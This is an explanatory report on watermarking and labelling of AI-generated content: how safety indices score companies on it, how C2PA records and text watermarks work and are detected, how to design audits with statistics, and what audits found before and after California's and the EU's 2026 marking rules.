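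The three Chinese companies share a single entry. It describes a 2025 national standard that requires explicit marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and adds that the government has acted against companies that don't comply. It cites no marked picture or text from any of the three. A legal duty, particularly an enforced one, is a reason to expect marking, but it doesn't show that the companies mark their output. FLI credited these companies with marking because the law requires it, while it looked for evidence of what the other six had done.

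The standard is also a poor measure of what happens outside the companies' own services, because DeepSeek and Z.ai, like Stability AI, let anyone download their models' weights.

The transparency index gave DeepSeek and Alibaba no point for detection. This doesn't contradict FLI's entry, because Wan and colleagues were looking for a disclosure about a particular model. They also collected most of their evidence before China's labelling requirements took effect in September 2025. But a reader who saw only the index would get quite a different impression of the companies from one who saw only FLI's entry.

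OpenAI's entry was already out of date when FLI sent the sheets to its reviewers on 3 June 2026. It lists OpenAI's images as carrying C2PA metadata and no watermark, citing a 2025 help page about DALL-E 3, an older image generator. OpenAI had announced in May that it was adopting the SynthID watermark for its images, so the entry made its marking look weaker than it was.

The entry for Google also seems out of date. FLI says that access to the SynthID detector is limited, citing a 2025 waiting list for journalists and researchers. Yet in January 2026 fact-checkers were already using Gemini and Google's reverse image search to find the watermark in the Maduro picture. The limit may still have applied to text, but FLI reports it for images too.

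These mistakes may have had little effect on the grades, since watermarking is one of nine indicators in one of six domains. Nobody outside the panel can check this, because the reviewers didn't grade indicators separately and FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

FLI doesn't describe a stage at which companies could correct the sheets before the reviewers read them. The transparency index has such a stage, and if FLI had one too, OpenAI would probably have pointed out that its sheet left out a watermark. But companies have much less reason to point out an error in their favour. If one of the Chinese companies wasn't labelling its images, it would have had little to gain from telling FLI.

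### Why OpenAI's position changes

OpenAI ranked first of sixteen companies on the White House commitments, second of nine in FLI's index, and seventh of thirteen in the transparency index. These results are compatible because the three projects measured different things.

The White House commitments deal mostly with safety practices, and OpenAI publishes a lot about those. In the transparency index, it earned four of the five points on safeguards built into the model and all five on safeguards after release. But a third of the index concerns what goes into a model, and OpenAI discloses very little about this, earning one of the twelve points on how it acquires training data and none of the fourteen on what the data contains and how much computing power it used. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their data, and that companies may treat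 their spending on computing as a competitive secret.

OpenAI's rank also depends on which companies each index includes. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the top three in the transparency index, aren't in FLI's index. Among the eight companies in both, OpenAI ranks third for transparency, behind Anthropic and Google. Its low position in the full transparency index is therefore due in large part to smaller companies and business suppliers that disclose more. The indices also cover different OpenAI models, o3 in 2025 and GPT-5.5 in 2026.

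Someone who wants to know whether OpenAI reports its safety tests should look at the indicators on safety testing, because the total score also covers electricity, data and staffing.

### Two narrower projects

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators in the frameworks domain of its own index. These indicators cover how a company identifies risks, what thresholds it sets, what it does when a model reaches one, and who is responsible. SaferAI also gave FLI the evidence it had collected, though FLI's reviewers did their own grading. If SaferAI and FLI agree about a framework, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both worked from much of the same material.

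A framework is easy to examine because it's public. Its text can show, for example, whether a company has set a measurable threshold, but not whether staff will act when a model crosses it. The company can also rewrite the framework later. FLI reports that four companies have done this with their pledges to pause development.

The *2025 AI Agent Index* covers products instead of companies, documenting 30 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement). The researchers collected information on each agent's design, capabilities and safety features from public sources and emails with the developers, and found that most developers shared little about safety. This focus is useful because a company may publish a long safety report on a model and very little about an agent that uses it. But the entries still rest largely on what developers say.

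### Objections to the indices

Companies can raise their scores by putting more effort into reporting. In the transparency index, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the other six. Wan and colleagues found that on 59 percent of the indicators about what goes into a model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. In FLI's index, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh.

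Part of this gap probably exists because companies that are already open are more willing to write reports. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on public material, such as a change log, which the researchers could find without the company's help. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these points, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the one in the total scores, so both explanations seem to contribute. Anthropic also outscored four of the companies that wrote their own reports, although it responded to its draft scores. The evidence about Grok's pictures would have hurt xAI's grades even if the company had answered the survey.

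The index's defenders can also point out that it is partly meant to get companies to report more. The White House scorecard found almost nothing public about how companies protect model weights. In the 2025 transparency index, eight of the thirteen companies disclosed their protections, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. This helps outsiders, but the scores still don't measure how well the companies protect their weights.

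FLI also lets reviewers use their discretion, so two reviewers could read the same sheet and give different grades because one cared more about benchmarks and the other about lawsuits. Different reviewers graded different domains, and readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The gap of 0.01 points between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is therefore little evidence that one did better than the other.

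Fixed weights would still involve judgement. The transparency index gives one point for a change log and one for testing a model's risks before release, though all thirteen companies earned the first and only four earned the second. A reviewer with discretion can treat the risk tests as more important. FLI also publishes its evidence, so readers who distrust a grade can check the sheet behind it, which is how the problems with the watermarking entries were found.

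One of FLI's ten indicators for information sharing is harder to defend. It tracks whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human abilities until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. FLI campaigned for the statement. A company could publish everything it knows about its models and still oppose a ban, so the indicator measures agreement with FLI more than openness.

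FLI groups this indicator with other forms of voluntary cooperation, such as signing the Seoul commitments. A company's willingness to accept limits on its work is also relevant to safety, and FLI is open about including the statement. If the reviewers gave all ten indicators equal weight, the difference between an F and an A+ on this one would change a company's overall score by about 0.07 points. That is small, but more than the 0.02 points by which OpenAI missed a C+. It would be better to leave endorsements out of the grade and report them separately. Another of the ten indicators covers whether the company answered FLI's own survey, which is easier to justify because the answers give the public new information.

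| Index | Evidence used | What the scorers verify | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index 2025 | Seven reports by companies, six compiled by researchers, and companies' responses to draft scores | That a disclosure exists and answers the question | The company discloses a lot about its main model |
| FLI AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Company documents, survey answers, benchmarks, research and news reports | Little directly, though benchmarks and news reports provide outside checks on some products | Reviewers think well of the practices described in the evidence |
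| SaferAI's ratings | Published safety frameworks | What the framework says | The company has a thorough policy on paper |
| 2025 AI Agent Index | Public information and emails with developers | That information about the agent is available | A fuller entry shows that the developer has shared more about that agent |

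## Testing whether content carries a mark

The indices mostly record what companies say about their marking. An outsider can look for the mark itself in a picture or passage of text taken directly from a company's tool. Anyone can check a C2PA record, but finding a watermark usually requires a detector that the company controls.

### Reading the record in a file

An AI tool that follows the C2PA standard attaches a manifest to each file it makes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the manifest as a set of signed statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The tool computes a short fingerprint of the file's contents, adds it to the manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. The tool also includes a certificate, which lets other people confirm whose signature it is without knowing the key. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate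 to confirm that they have reached the right site.

To read the record, a tester opens the file in a free viewer such as the Content Credentials Verify tool. The viewer recomputes the fingerprint, compares it with the one in the manifest, checks the signature and shows who signed. The signer's name matters because a valid signature from an unknown company is little evidence of where a picture came from. To help with this, the C2PA coalition runs a conformance programme, which according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) certifies the tools that write and read the records and the authorities that issue certificates.

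A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the signed statements since the tool signed them. It can't reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that a scene happened, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, notes that the check on the picture itself ignores changes within an "exclusion range", a part of the file that the fingerprint leaves out. These limits matter little if a company claims only that its pictures leave its app with a signed record of their AI origin.

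Finding out whether the record survives posting takes more work. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 pictures and videos with ten AI tools and checked each file with a metadata viewer, the Verify tool, OpenAI's detector and the SynthID check in Gemini. They then posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, recorded any labels after 24 hours, downloaded what the platforms allowed and ran the same four checks again. As in the Washington Post's test, they could tell which signals were lost on the platforms because they had checked the originals.

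### Running a company's detector

Watermarks can survive where platforms strip metadata, but reading one requires a detector designed for its pattern, and companies mostly supply their own detectors. The table lists several detectors that outsiders could use in 2026, with details from the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight (2026) and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

| Company | Content | Marks the detector looks for | Who can use it |
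|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, audio, video | SynthID, C2PA | Anyone, through Gemini |
| OpenAI | Images, audio | SynthID, C2PA | Anyone |
| Meta | Images, audio, video | Content Seal, Meta's own watermark | Anyone, as a preview |
| TikTok | Images, video | Invisible watermarks, C2PA | Anyone, as a preview |
| Anthropic | Files made with Claude | C2PA | Anyone |
| Anthropic | Text | Claude's text watermark | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers |

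It isn't always clear which content a detector covers. EBU Spotlight says that Google's detector works only on content from Google's own tools, but Rijsbosch and colleagues list Google's SynthID watermark among the signals in files from OpenAI and the video-tool company Runway.

To measure how well a detector works, a tester needs files of known origin. The detector scores a hit when it finds the mark in a marked file, a miss when it doesn't, and a false alarm when it reports a mark in a file that has none, such as an ordinary photograph. The tester should count misses separately for untouched files and for copies that have been cropped, compressed or photographed from a screen. EBU Spotlight found that Google's detector missed a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image, and cites a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Neither failure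 shows that the original files lacked a watermark.

A miss can also mean that the company hadn't started marking yet. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) ran OpenAI's detector on 200 images from X made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The detector found a SynthID watermark in 36 of them, or 18 percent, and in none of the non-AI images. It found no watermark in the 145 images posted from 21 to 24 April 2026, but found one in 13 of the 18 posted on 25 April. OpenAI had apparently switched the watermark on around then, shortly before announcing it in May. Most of the 164 images without a hit were probably never marked, so the 18 percent rate is weak evidence that the detector often misses marks or that OpenAI rarely adds them.

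A detector that raises no false alarms on n unmarked files could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 3/n, at the 95 percent confidence level. For 200 photographs, that is 1.5 percent, which would mean many wrongly flagged pictures on a large platform.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, picking each at random according to the probabilities it gives every possible next token. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and it hardly matters which. Normally a random number determines the choice, but with a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they follow the pattern it produces.

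Anthropic describes its method as a version of SynthID-Text, which was developed at Google DeepMind (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*). SynthID-Text picks each token through a small knockout tournament. The system combines the last four tokens with the key and uses the result to score every token in the vocabulary 0 or 1 for each round. The model then draws a set of candidates using its ordinary probabilities, so a likely token can appear several times.

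A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates. Suppose the model draws "grey" four times, "overcast" three times and "windy" once, and that the key gives these scores:

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| overcast | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The system pairs the candidates at random. The higher-scoring word in each pair advances, and the system breaks ties at random. Suppose "grey" loses to "overcast" in two of the first four pairs. The third pair is "grey" against "grey", so one copy advances. In the fourth, "windy" ties with "overcast" and advances by chance. In round 2, "overcast" beats "windy", while "grey" ties with the other "overcast" and advances by chance. In the final, "overcast" beats "grey" and becomes the next word.

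If the previous four tokens were different, the scores would be different too, and "grey" might win. When each match has two words, every word's chance of winning, averaged over all possible scores, is the same as its chance of being chosen by the unmarked model, so a reader sees nothing unusual in a single response. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their experiments.

The detector uses the key, but not the model, to recalculate the scores for each token in a passage. It then averages them over every token and every round. Text written without the key averages about 0.5, because the scores are unrelated to the writer's choice of words. Marked text averages higher, because words with a score of 1 tend to win.

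### How much text a detector needs

An older and simpler watermark makes the statistics easier to follow. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, use the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then make the green tokens somewhat more likely. The lists change with every token. A person who doesn't know them will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts, while the marked model will use more. The detector counts the green tokens and computes:

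z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, g is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The expected number of green tokens in unmarked text is γT. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually varies from γT by chance. So z is how many standard deviations the count is above γT.

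Suppose half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and 64 percent of the tokens in a passage are green. A 200-token passage would then have 128 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07, so z is 28 / 7.07, or about 4.0. A 25-token passage would have 16 green tokens, compared with the 12.5 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 2.5, so z is 3.5 / 2.5, or 1.4. About one in nine unmarked passages of this length would have at least 16 green tokens by chance, so this result is only weak evidence of a mark.

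Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z > 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. The exact value for the passage with 128 green tokens is 3.96, so it would just miss. A strict threshold makes sense for a detector used on a large scale, since even at this rate a million human-written essays would produce about 30 false alarms.

If the share of green tokens stays the same, z grows with the square root of the passage's length. A passage with 64 percent green tokens needs a little over 200 tokens to reach a z of 4, but one with 55 percent needs 1,600. The EU's Code of Practice on marking AI content exempts text under about 200 tokens, according to *Provenance, Not Proof*, a commentary from the United Nations University.

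Factual text and code tend to have a lower share because the model has fewer real choices. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", whichever list it is on. A program may stop working if the model swaps one term for another. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector caught 98.4 percent of the 200-token passages they generated, which were mostly news-like text. It mainly missed passages where the model had little choice, often because it was repeating memorised text. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, applied SynthID-Text to two open models and found that detection on code was barely better than chance.

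A detector can also miss ordinary prose from a marked model, even when no one has edited it. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) generated five marked texts with Google's open Gemma model. Before any editing, one scored 0.505, below the detector's threshold of 0.52. Five texts are too few to estimate a miss rate.

A missing mark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote a text or that a picture is a photograph. Anthropic says its key can only help answer whether Claude was partly responsible for a text. A mark doesn't prove authorship either, because someone who writes an essay and asks Claude to rework it may get back marked text, although the ideas and much of the wording are their own.

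### Designing an audit

The audit's results apply only to what the tester samples, so the first step is to list the products, types of content, access routes and settings that the company's claim covers. Anthropic's help page, for example, says that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes certain settings that control how the model picks words, and that C2PA records appear only where a service lets Claude create files. A tester who used only the ordinary chat app would miss both exceptions. The prompts also need to produce content that the claim covers. According to *AI Watermarking* (2026), Meta puts its visible mark specifically on photorealistic images, so a cartoon without one doesn't contradict Meta's claim.

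A tester checking platform labels should also look at each post on several devices. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a 2025 audit that found Instagram's labels didn't appear on its website, although they do now. On YouTube and Instagram, some labels appear only in the description, where a viewer has to click to find them.

The sample should include unmarked controls. Ordinary photographs show how often a platform wrongly labels real pictures. The upload experiment did not measure this, because all 17 of its files came from AI tools. AI content without a machine-readable mark shows whether a platform relies on something other than marks. YouTube labelled the video from Luma, an AI video tool, even though it had only a visible watermark. The reason may be the internal detection system that YouTube says it also has.

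The tester should write down the scoring rule before collecting results. The rule has to cover whether a label in the description counts, how long to wait for a label, and what to do when an upload fails or someone adds a label by hand. A tester who settles these questions afterwards can push the result up or down without meaning to. For instance, if 30 of 100 posts have a label on the picture and another 25 have one only in the description, the platform's score is 30 or 55 percent, depending on whether description labels count.

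The report should then give an interval as well as a percentage, because another set of uploads would probably give a slightly different number. If a platform labels 15 of 105 test uploads, or about 14 percent, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 9 to 22 percent by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. Four times as many uploads with the same share labelled would narrow the interval to about 11 to 18 percent.

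The calculation assumes that the 105 uploads are independent random draws from the content the tester wants to know about, but testers usually pick their own tools and prompts. If they choose the best-known AI tools, the platform may recognise content from those more easily than content from the tools behind most of the AI content people see. No interval corrects for this bias, and more uploads of the same kind would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

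Hand-picked files also tend to resemble each other. Suppose the 105 uploads are 15 pictures from each of seven tools, and the platform labels every picture from one tool and none from the others. The score is still 15 out of 105, but the test shows only that the platform recognises one tool in seven. Treating the tools as the sample gives an interval of about 3 to 51 percent. Reporting the results for each tool separately and describing the total as the result for these 105 files would be more informative. The same applies to the upload experiment by Rijsbosch and colleagues, which covered many tools but used one prompt and at most one picture and one video from each.

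### When the company holds the key

Most watermark tests still depend on the company being tested, which could change its detector between tests. People can remove marks deliberately and sometimes forge them, so companies have a legitimate reason to keep their keys secret. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement with their own detector.

A tester can reduce the problem by mixing fresh outputs with unmarked controls and not telling the company which are which. If the detector flags nearly all the outputs and none of the controls, the company can evidently recognise its own content. This doesn't prove that it uses a watermark, because it could instead keep a record of everything its model generates and search it for matches, an approach described by Dathathri and colleagues.

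*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) introduced tests for a watermark that need only a model's answers, not the key. In one, the tester repeatedly asks the model to finish a sentence with a random word from a short list, varying the start of the sentence and, separately, the few tokens just before the choice. In a watermark like SynthID-Text, those last tokens, together with the key, help determine which words become more likely. If the model tends to choose the same word after the same last tokens, however the sentence begins, a watermark may be the cause.

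Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried this on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Ten versions of the test found no watermark. SynthID-Text skips the watermark when a run of tokens repeats. If Claude's system does the same and also counts tokens in the user's prompt, phrases that Claude copies from the prompt go unmarked. This could explain the result, because the test measures those phrases. When Desyatirikov changed SynthID-Text on an open model to count the prompt, the test stopped finding a watermark that was still active. The ten failures are therefore weak evidence that Fable's text was unmarked.

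In a redesigned test, Claude had to write out a number of forty digits before choosing a word, and only the last digit varied. Fable's preference for its favourite word moved by 57 percentage points depending on that digit. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic then listed as unmarked, the figures were 7 and 12 points. The main statistical test also pointed to an effect in Fable. But Desyatirikov had decided beforehand that the result would count only if Claude's refusals to answer weren't concentrated on particular digits. Fable refused 44 percent of the time, and more often for some digits than others, so Desyatirikov reported the test as inconclusive. (There was no outside timestamp on the plan, so readers have to trust that it came first.)

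The controls were also less reassuring than they looked. An unmarked open model from another company shifted by 59 points in the same test, so a large shift can occur without a watermark. The best evidence came in November 2026, after Anthropic began listing Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as marked. Sonnet 5's shift rose from 12 to 47 points on the same prompts, with no refusals and a pattern much like Fable's. Comparing a model with itself is better than comparing it with a related model, though it assumes that Anthropic changed nothing else. Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear shift, and Desyatirikov couldn't explain why. The paper concludes that a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's behaviour, but that only Anthropic's detector could confirm it.

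*Watermarks Without Verification* separates what outsiders can test from what they can't. They can inspect the text to check Anthropic's statement that the watermark adds no hidden characters, and the statement holds up. Testing whether the watermark affects the quality of Claude's writing would require matching outputs with and without it, which only Anthropic can supply. Studies of SynthID-Text on open models help, but they don't show which settings Anthropic uses. Google compared marked and unmarked answers in nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings, but nobody outside Google has repeated that experiment.

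Anthropic also says the watermark can't identify a user. The published method puts no personal information in the text, but a company could give each customer a different key and trace a passage by checking which key matches. No outside test can distinguish this from a single shared key, so an independent auditor would have to examine how Anthropic manages its keys.

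## What audits of marking found before and after the law required it

Outsiders tested companies' marking before and after 2 August 2026, when California and the European Union began to require it. In some tests they looked for marks in files from AI tools, in others for labels on social platforms, and in one for detectors. The tests measured different things, so a higher percentage in a later one isn't necessarily progress.

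### Fifty image generators in 2025

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 systems that generate images from text prompts. They searched Google for "AI image generation" and found ten systems from companies that had their own image models and offered a free tool. Another 30, mostly apps and websites built on someone else's model, came from the top results for the same search on Google and in Apple's App Store. The last ten were popular models and apps on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

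The researchers made at least two pictures with each system on its standard settings. One prompt was for a PhD student and the other for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused to draw Trump, they asked for a deepfake of a flood in Maastricht. They then read the company's documentation and any public code, inspected the files' metadata, and ran the files through the C2PA verifier, Google's SynthID detector, and the detector for an open-source watermark that Stability AI and another model developer, Black Forest Labs, use.

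A system counted as marked if the researchers detected a machine-readable mark or if the documentation described one. A system got an intermediate rating if they found a watermark in only some of its pictures. The table groups their results by type of system.

| Type of system | Number tested | Marked | Marked in some pictures | No mark found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
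| Built on a named model from another company | 15 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Own brand, underlying model not named | 15 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| All | 50 | 14 | 5 | 31 |

The headline figure of 38 percent includes the five systems with intermediate ratings. Without them it would be 28 percent.

The researchers also looked for a visible AI label within the deepfake picture. The paper's abstract puts the share of systems with one at 8 percent, but its results section puts it at 18 percent. The detailed ratings show that the lower figure counts only the four systems that always added a label. The higher figure also counts five with intermediate ratings, which let users remove the label, for example by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. The abstract does include intermediate ratings in its 38 percent for marking. Treating them the same way in both figures would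 give either 28 percent for marking and 8 percent for labels, or 38 and 18 percent.

Many of the marks were also easy to lose. Eleven of the 19 marked systems used metadata without an invisible watermark. The other eight had a watermark, but five of them included it in only some pictures. Rijsbosch and colleagues doubt that systems with only ordinary metadata would meet the EU's requirement for robust marking.

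Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI were the five White House signatories with tools in the sample, and all five marked their pictures. This supports the points that Wang and colleagues gave them based on company documents. But Ideogram, Midjourney, Runway and xAI hadn't signed and also marked theirs, so the White House promise can't be the only reason that companies marked content.

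The study also casts doubt on two entries in FLI's watermarking sheet. In June 2026 FLI listed no marking for Mistral or xAI, but a year earlier Rijsbosch and colleagues had found C2PA records on pictures from Mistral's chatbot and AI metadata on pictures from xAI. The companies might have stopped marking in between, but it seems more likely that FLI missed the marks because it worked mainly from documents.

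Marks often disappeared when one company built on another's model. Six systems carried the open-source watermark without any mention of it, but many others that used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs had no detectable watermark. Two of Stability AI's own models produced unmarked pictures when the researchers ran them through Hugging Face's web page. The White House scorecard gave Stability AI a point for marking pictures from its API, but did not account for pictures made with its models elsewhere.

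The 38 percent is a share of systems, not pictures, so ChatGPT counts the same as an app with far fewer users. If the large companies' tools produce most of the pictures people see, the share of pictures marked when generated could be much higher. Some systems counted as unmarked may also have used a mark that the researchers couldn't detect, either because the company kept its detector private or because saving a picture from a tool with no download button removed the metadata.

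### Labels on five platforms

Indicator, the publication behind Mantzarlis's guide to AI labels, tested whether platforms label AI-generated content once it is posted. Over three weeks in autumn 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, labelling 55 percent. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but none from other companies' tools, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools.

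The companies behind these platforms had promised to help users recognise AI content, though none of the promises Indicator quotes included a success rate. LinkedIn's Patrick Corrigan made the most sweeping one, writing in May 2024 of a commitment to an experience in which "everyone can accurately identify AI-generated images and video". Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute Indicator's findings and described labelling as a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI didn't respond.

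In spring 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14 percent. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

These rates are probably higher than for AI content in general, because all three toolmakers in the spring audit had promised to work on marking, and Google and Meta each own one of the platforms. A platform that relies on marks has little chance of recognising pictures from the 31 systems in the 2025 study that had no detectable mark.

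TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*. That figure may well be accurate, and it doesn't conflict with Indicator's result, because TikTok could have tagged 3 billion AI videos and missed 6 billion others. A reader would need the total number of AI videos on TikTok to know whether 3 billion is a lot.

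### Whose failure it was

The overall rates combine failures by generators with failures by platforms. In spring 2026, Indicator found one clear gap on the generator's side. Meta didn't seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures and videos from its meta.ai site, although it sits on the steering committee of the C2PA coalition. Meta may still have put its invisible watermark in those files, but other platforms look for the industry's standard metadata, which the files seemed to lack.

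TikTok's record in October suggests a failure on the platform's side, because TikTok could label AI videos it had made itself. The Washington Post's test is better evidence, because its clip still had a marker at upload. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. In such cases, viewers see no label even though the generator marked the content.

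When Instagram fails to label a picture from Meta's own tool, either the tool left out the mark or Instagram ignored it. The difference matters less for judging Meta, because the company controls both and is responsible either way.

Mixing the two failures also makes it harder to interpret the improvement between the audits. Suppose a platform labels 60 percent of the files that carry a readable mark and none of the others. If the generators mark half of the test files, the platform's score is 30 percent. If they start marking 90 percent, its score rises to 54 percent, though the platform hasn't changed anything. Indicator found that Google was applying C2PA metadata more consistently in spring than in October, which may explain at least part of the platforms' improvement. An audit can avoid this problem by calculating each platform's rate only from files that carried a readable mark at upload.

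### What the laws require

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), in the California Business and Professions Code, was due to take effect in January 2026, but the state postponed it to 2 August, the same day the marking rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect. The table compares the two as they stood on that date.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who must mark content | Makers of generative AI systems that the public in California can use and that have over a million monthly visitors or users | Providers of generative AI systems, including companies elsewhere if people use the output in the EU |
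| Types of content | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio, text |
| Machine-readable mark | Gives the company, the system and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, where feasible | "Effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as technically feasible |
| Detector | Free and open to the public, for the company's own content | Content must be detectable as AI-generated, but Article 50 doesn't specify a public tool |
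| Visible label | The company must offer users the option of one | A business or professional who publishes a deepfake must disclose it |
| Penalty | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover |
| Systems already on the market | No extra time | Until 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marks |

Compliance with either law is much easier to check than compliance with the White House text. California, for example, requires that the company's own detector can find the hidden mark. If the detector finds no mark in a picture straight from the generator, the company appears to have missed the requirement, whether the mark or the detector is at fault. Some wording is still vague, such as California's requirement that the mark be "extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible.

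The penalties differ a lot. In California, a single violation that lasted a year would cost a company about $1.8 million if a court counted each day as a separate violation. For a company with €50 billion in annual turnover, a 3 percent penalty would be €1.5 billion.

California changed its law again after eight weeks. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 30 September removed the threshold of a million users, so the law now covers small providers. The amendment also lets companies offer the detector through a qualifying third party. An auditor who finds no detector on a company's own website therefore has to check whether a third party offers it before concluding that the company has broken the law.

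In August, neither law covered the main failure found in Indicator's platform audits. From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to look for standard provenance data and show users what they find, and will forbid them from knowingly removing that data when they can avoid doing so. Article 50 applies to companies that provide AI systems and to businesses and professionals who use them, but it places no general labelling duty on platforms that only host other people's posts.

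China acted earlier, in 2025, and its rules cover platforms. Its standard also requires explicit marks on text, which readers can see without a key or a detector, while the EU's rule for providers requires only a machine-readable mark.

Medianews' *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści* (2026), a Polish report on the December deadline, lists exemptions from the EU's rule: spelling and grammar checks, minor cropping, very short outputs such as single words, and source code. These come from the European Commission's non-binding guidelines. The exemption for code makes sense because watermarks in code are hard to detect.

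### The EU code of practice

Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice on how to mark content, because Article 50 doesn't specify a method. According to Medianews, companies that sign the code's first section agree to mark content with at least two techniques at once, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. A picture with only C2PA metadata would not meet the two-technique commitment.

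The European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign must still show that their own approach complies with the law, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff notes in *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026).

About 190 organisations had signed some part of the code by the end of July. By 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. Those 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and many small firms. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, Stability AI, TikTok and xAI aren't among the 103.

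The list of signatories is a poor guide to which companies mark their content. Adobe is one of the main companies behind C2PA, and in the 2025 study its Firefly tool had both a machine-readable mark and a visible label. Midjourney and xAI also marked their images at that time. A signature shows which standard a company has agreed to let regulators hold it to, but outsiders still have to test the files to find out whether they are marked.

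### The first test after the deadline

In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked whether companies had built the detectors that California now required. They chose thirteen providers that passed the threshold of a million monthly users, according to web traffic estimates from Semrush or Similarweb: Adobe, ElevenLabs, Google, HeyGen, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Suno, Synthesia, TikTok and xAI's Grok. They left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or videos.

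Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests. Seven of the thirteen companies didn't appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the six that did, only one had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own AI tool.

The first result is fairly strong evidence that companies failed to follow through, because the law required the tool to be public and two experienced teams couldn't find it. It doesn't prove that seven companies broke the law. Estimates of web traffic can be wrong, and California lets a company limit access to its detector when there is a demonstrable security risk. Indicator itself calls this a "seeming contravention". In the EU, the systems that these companies had released before August still had four months to comply.

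The second result is harder to interpret. It shows only whether a detector recognised every image, so a detector that misses one image in fifty gets the same result as one that misses forty. This is a reasonable way to check a company's claim that it marks everything, but it is too crude to measure how well a detector works. Some of the missed images may also have had no mark.

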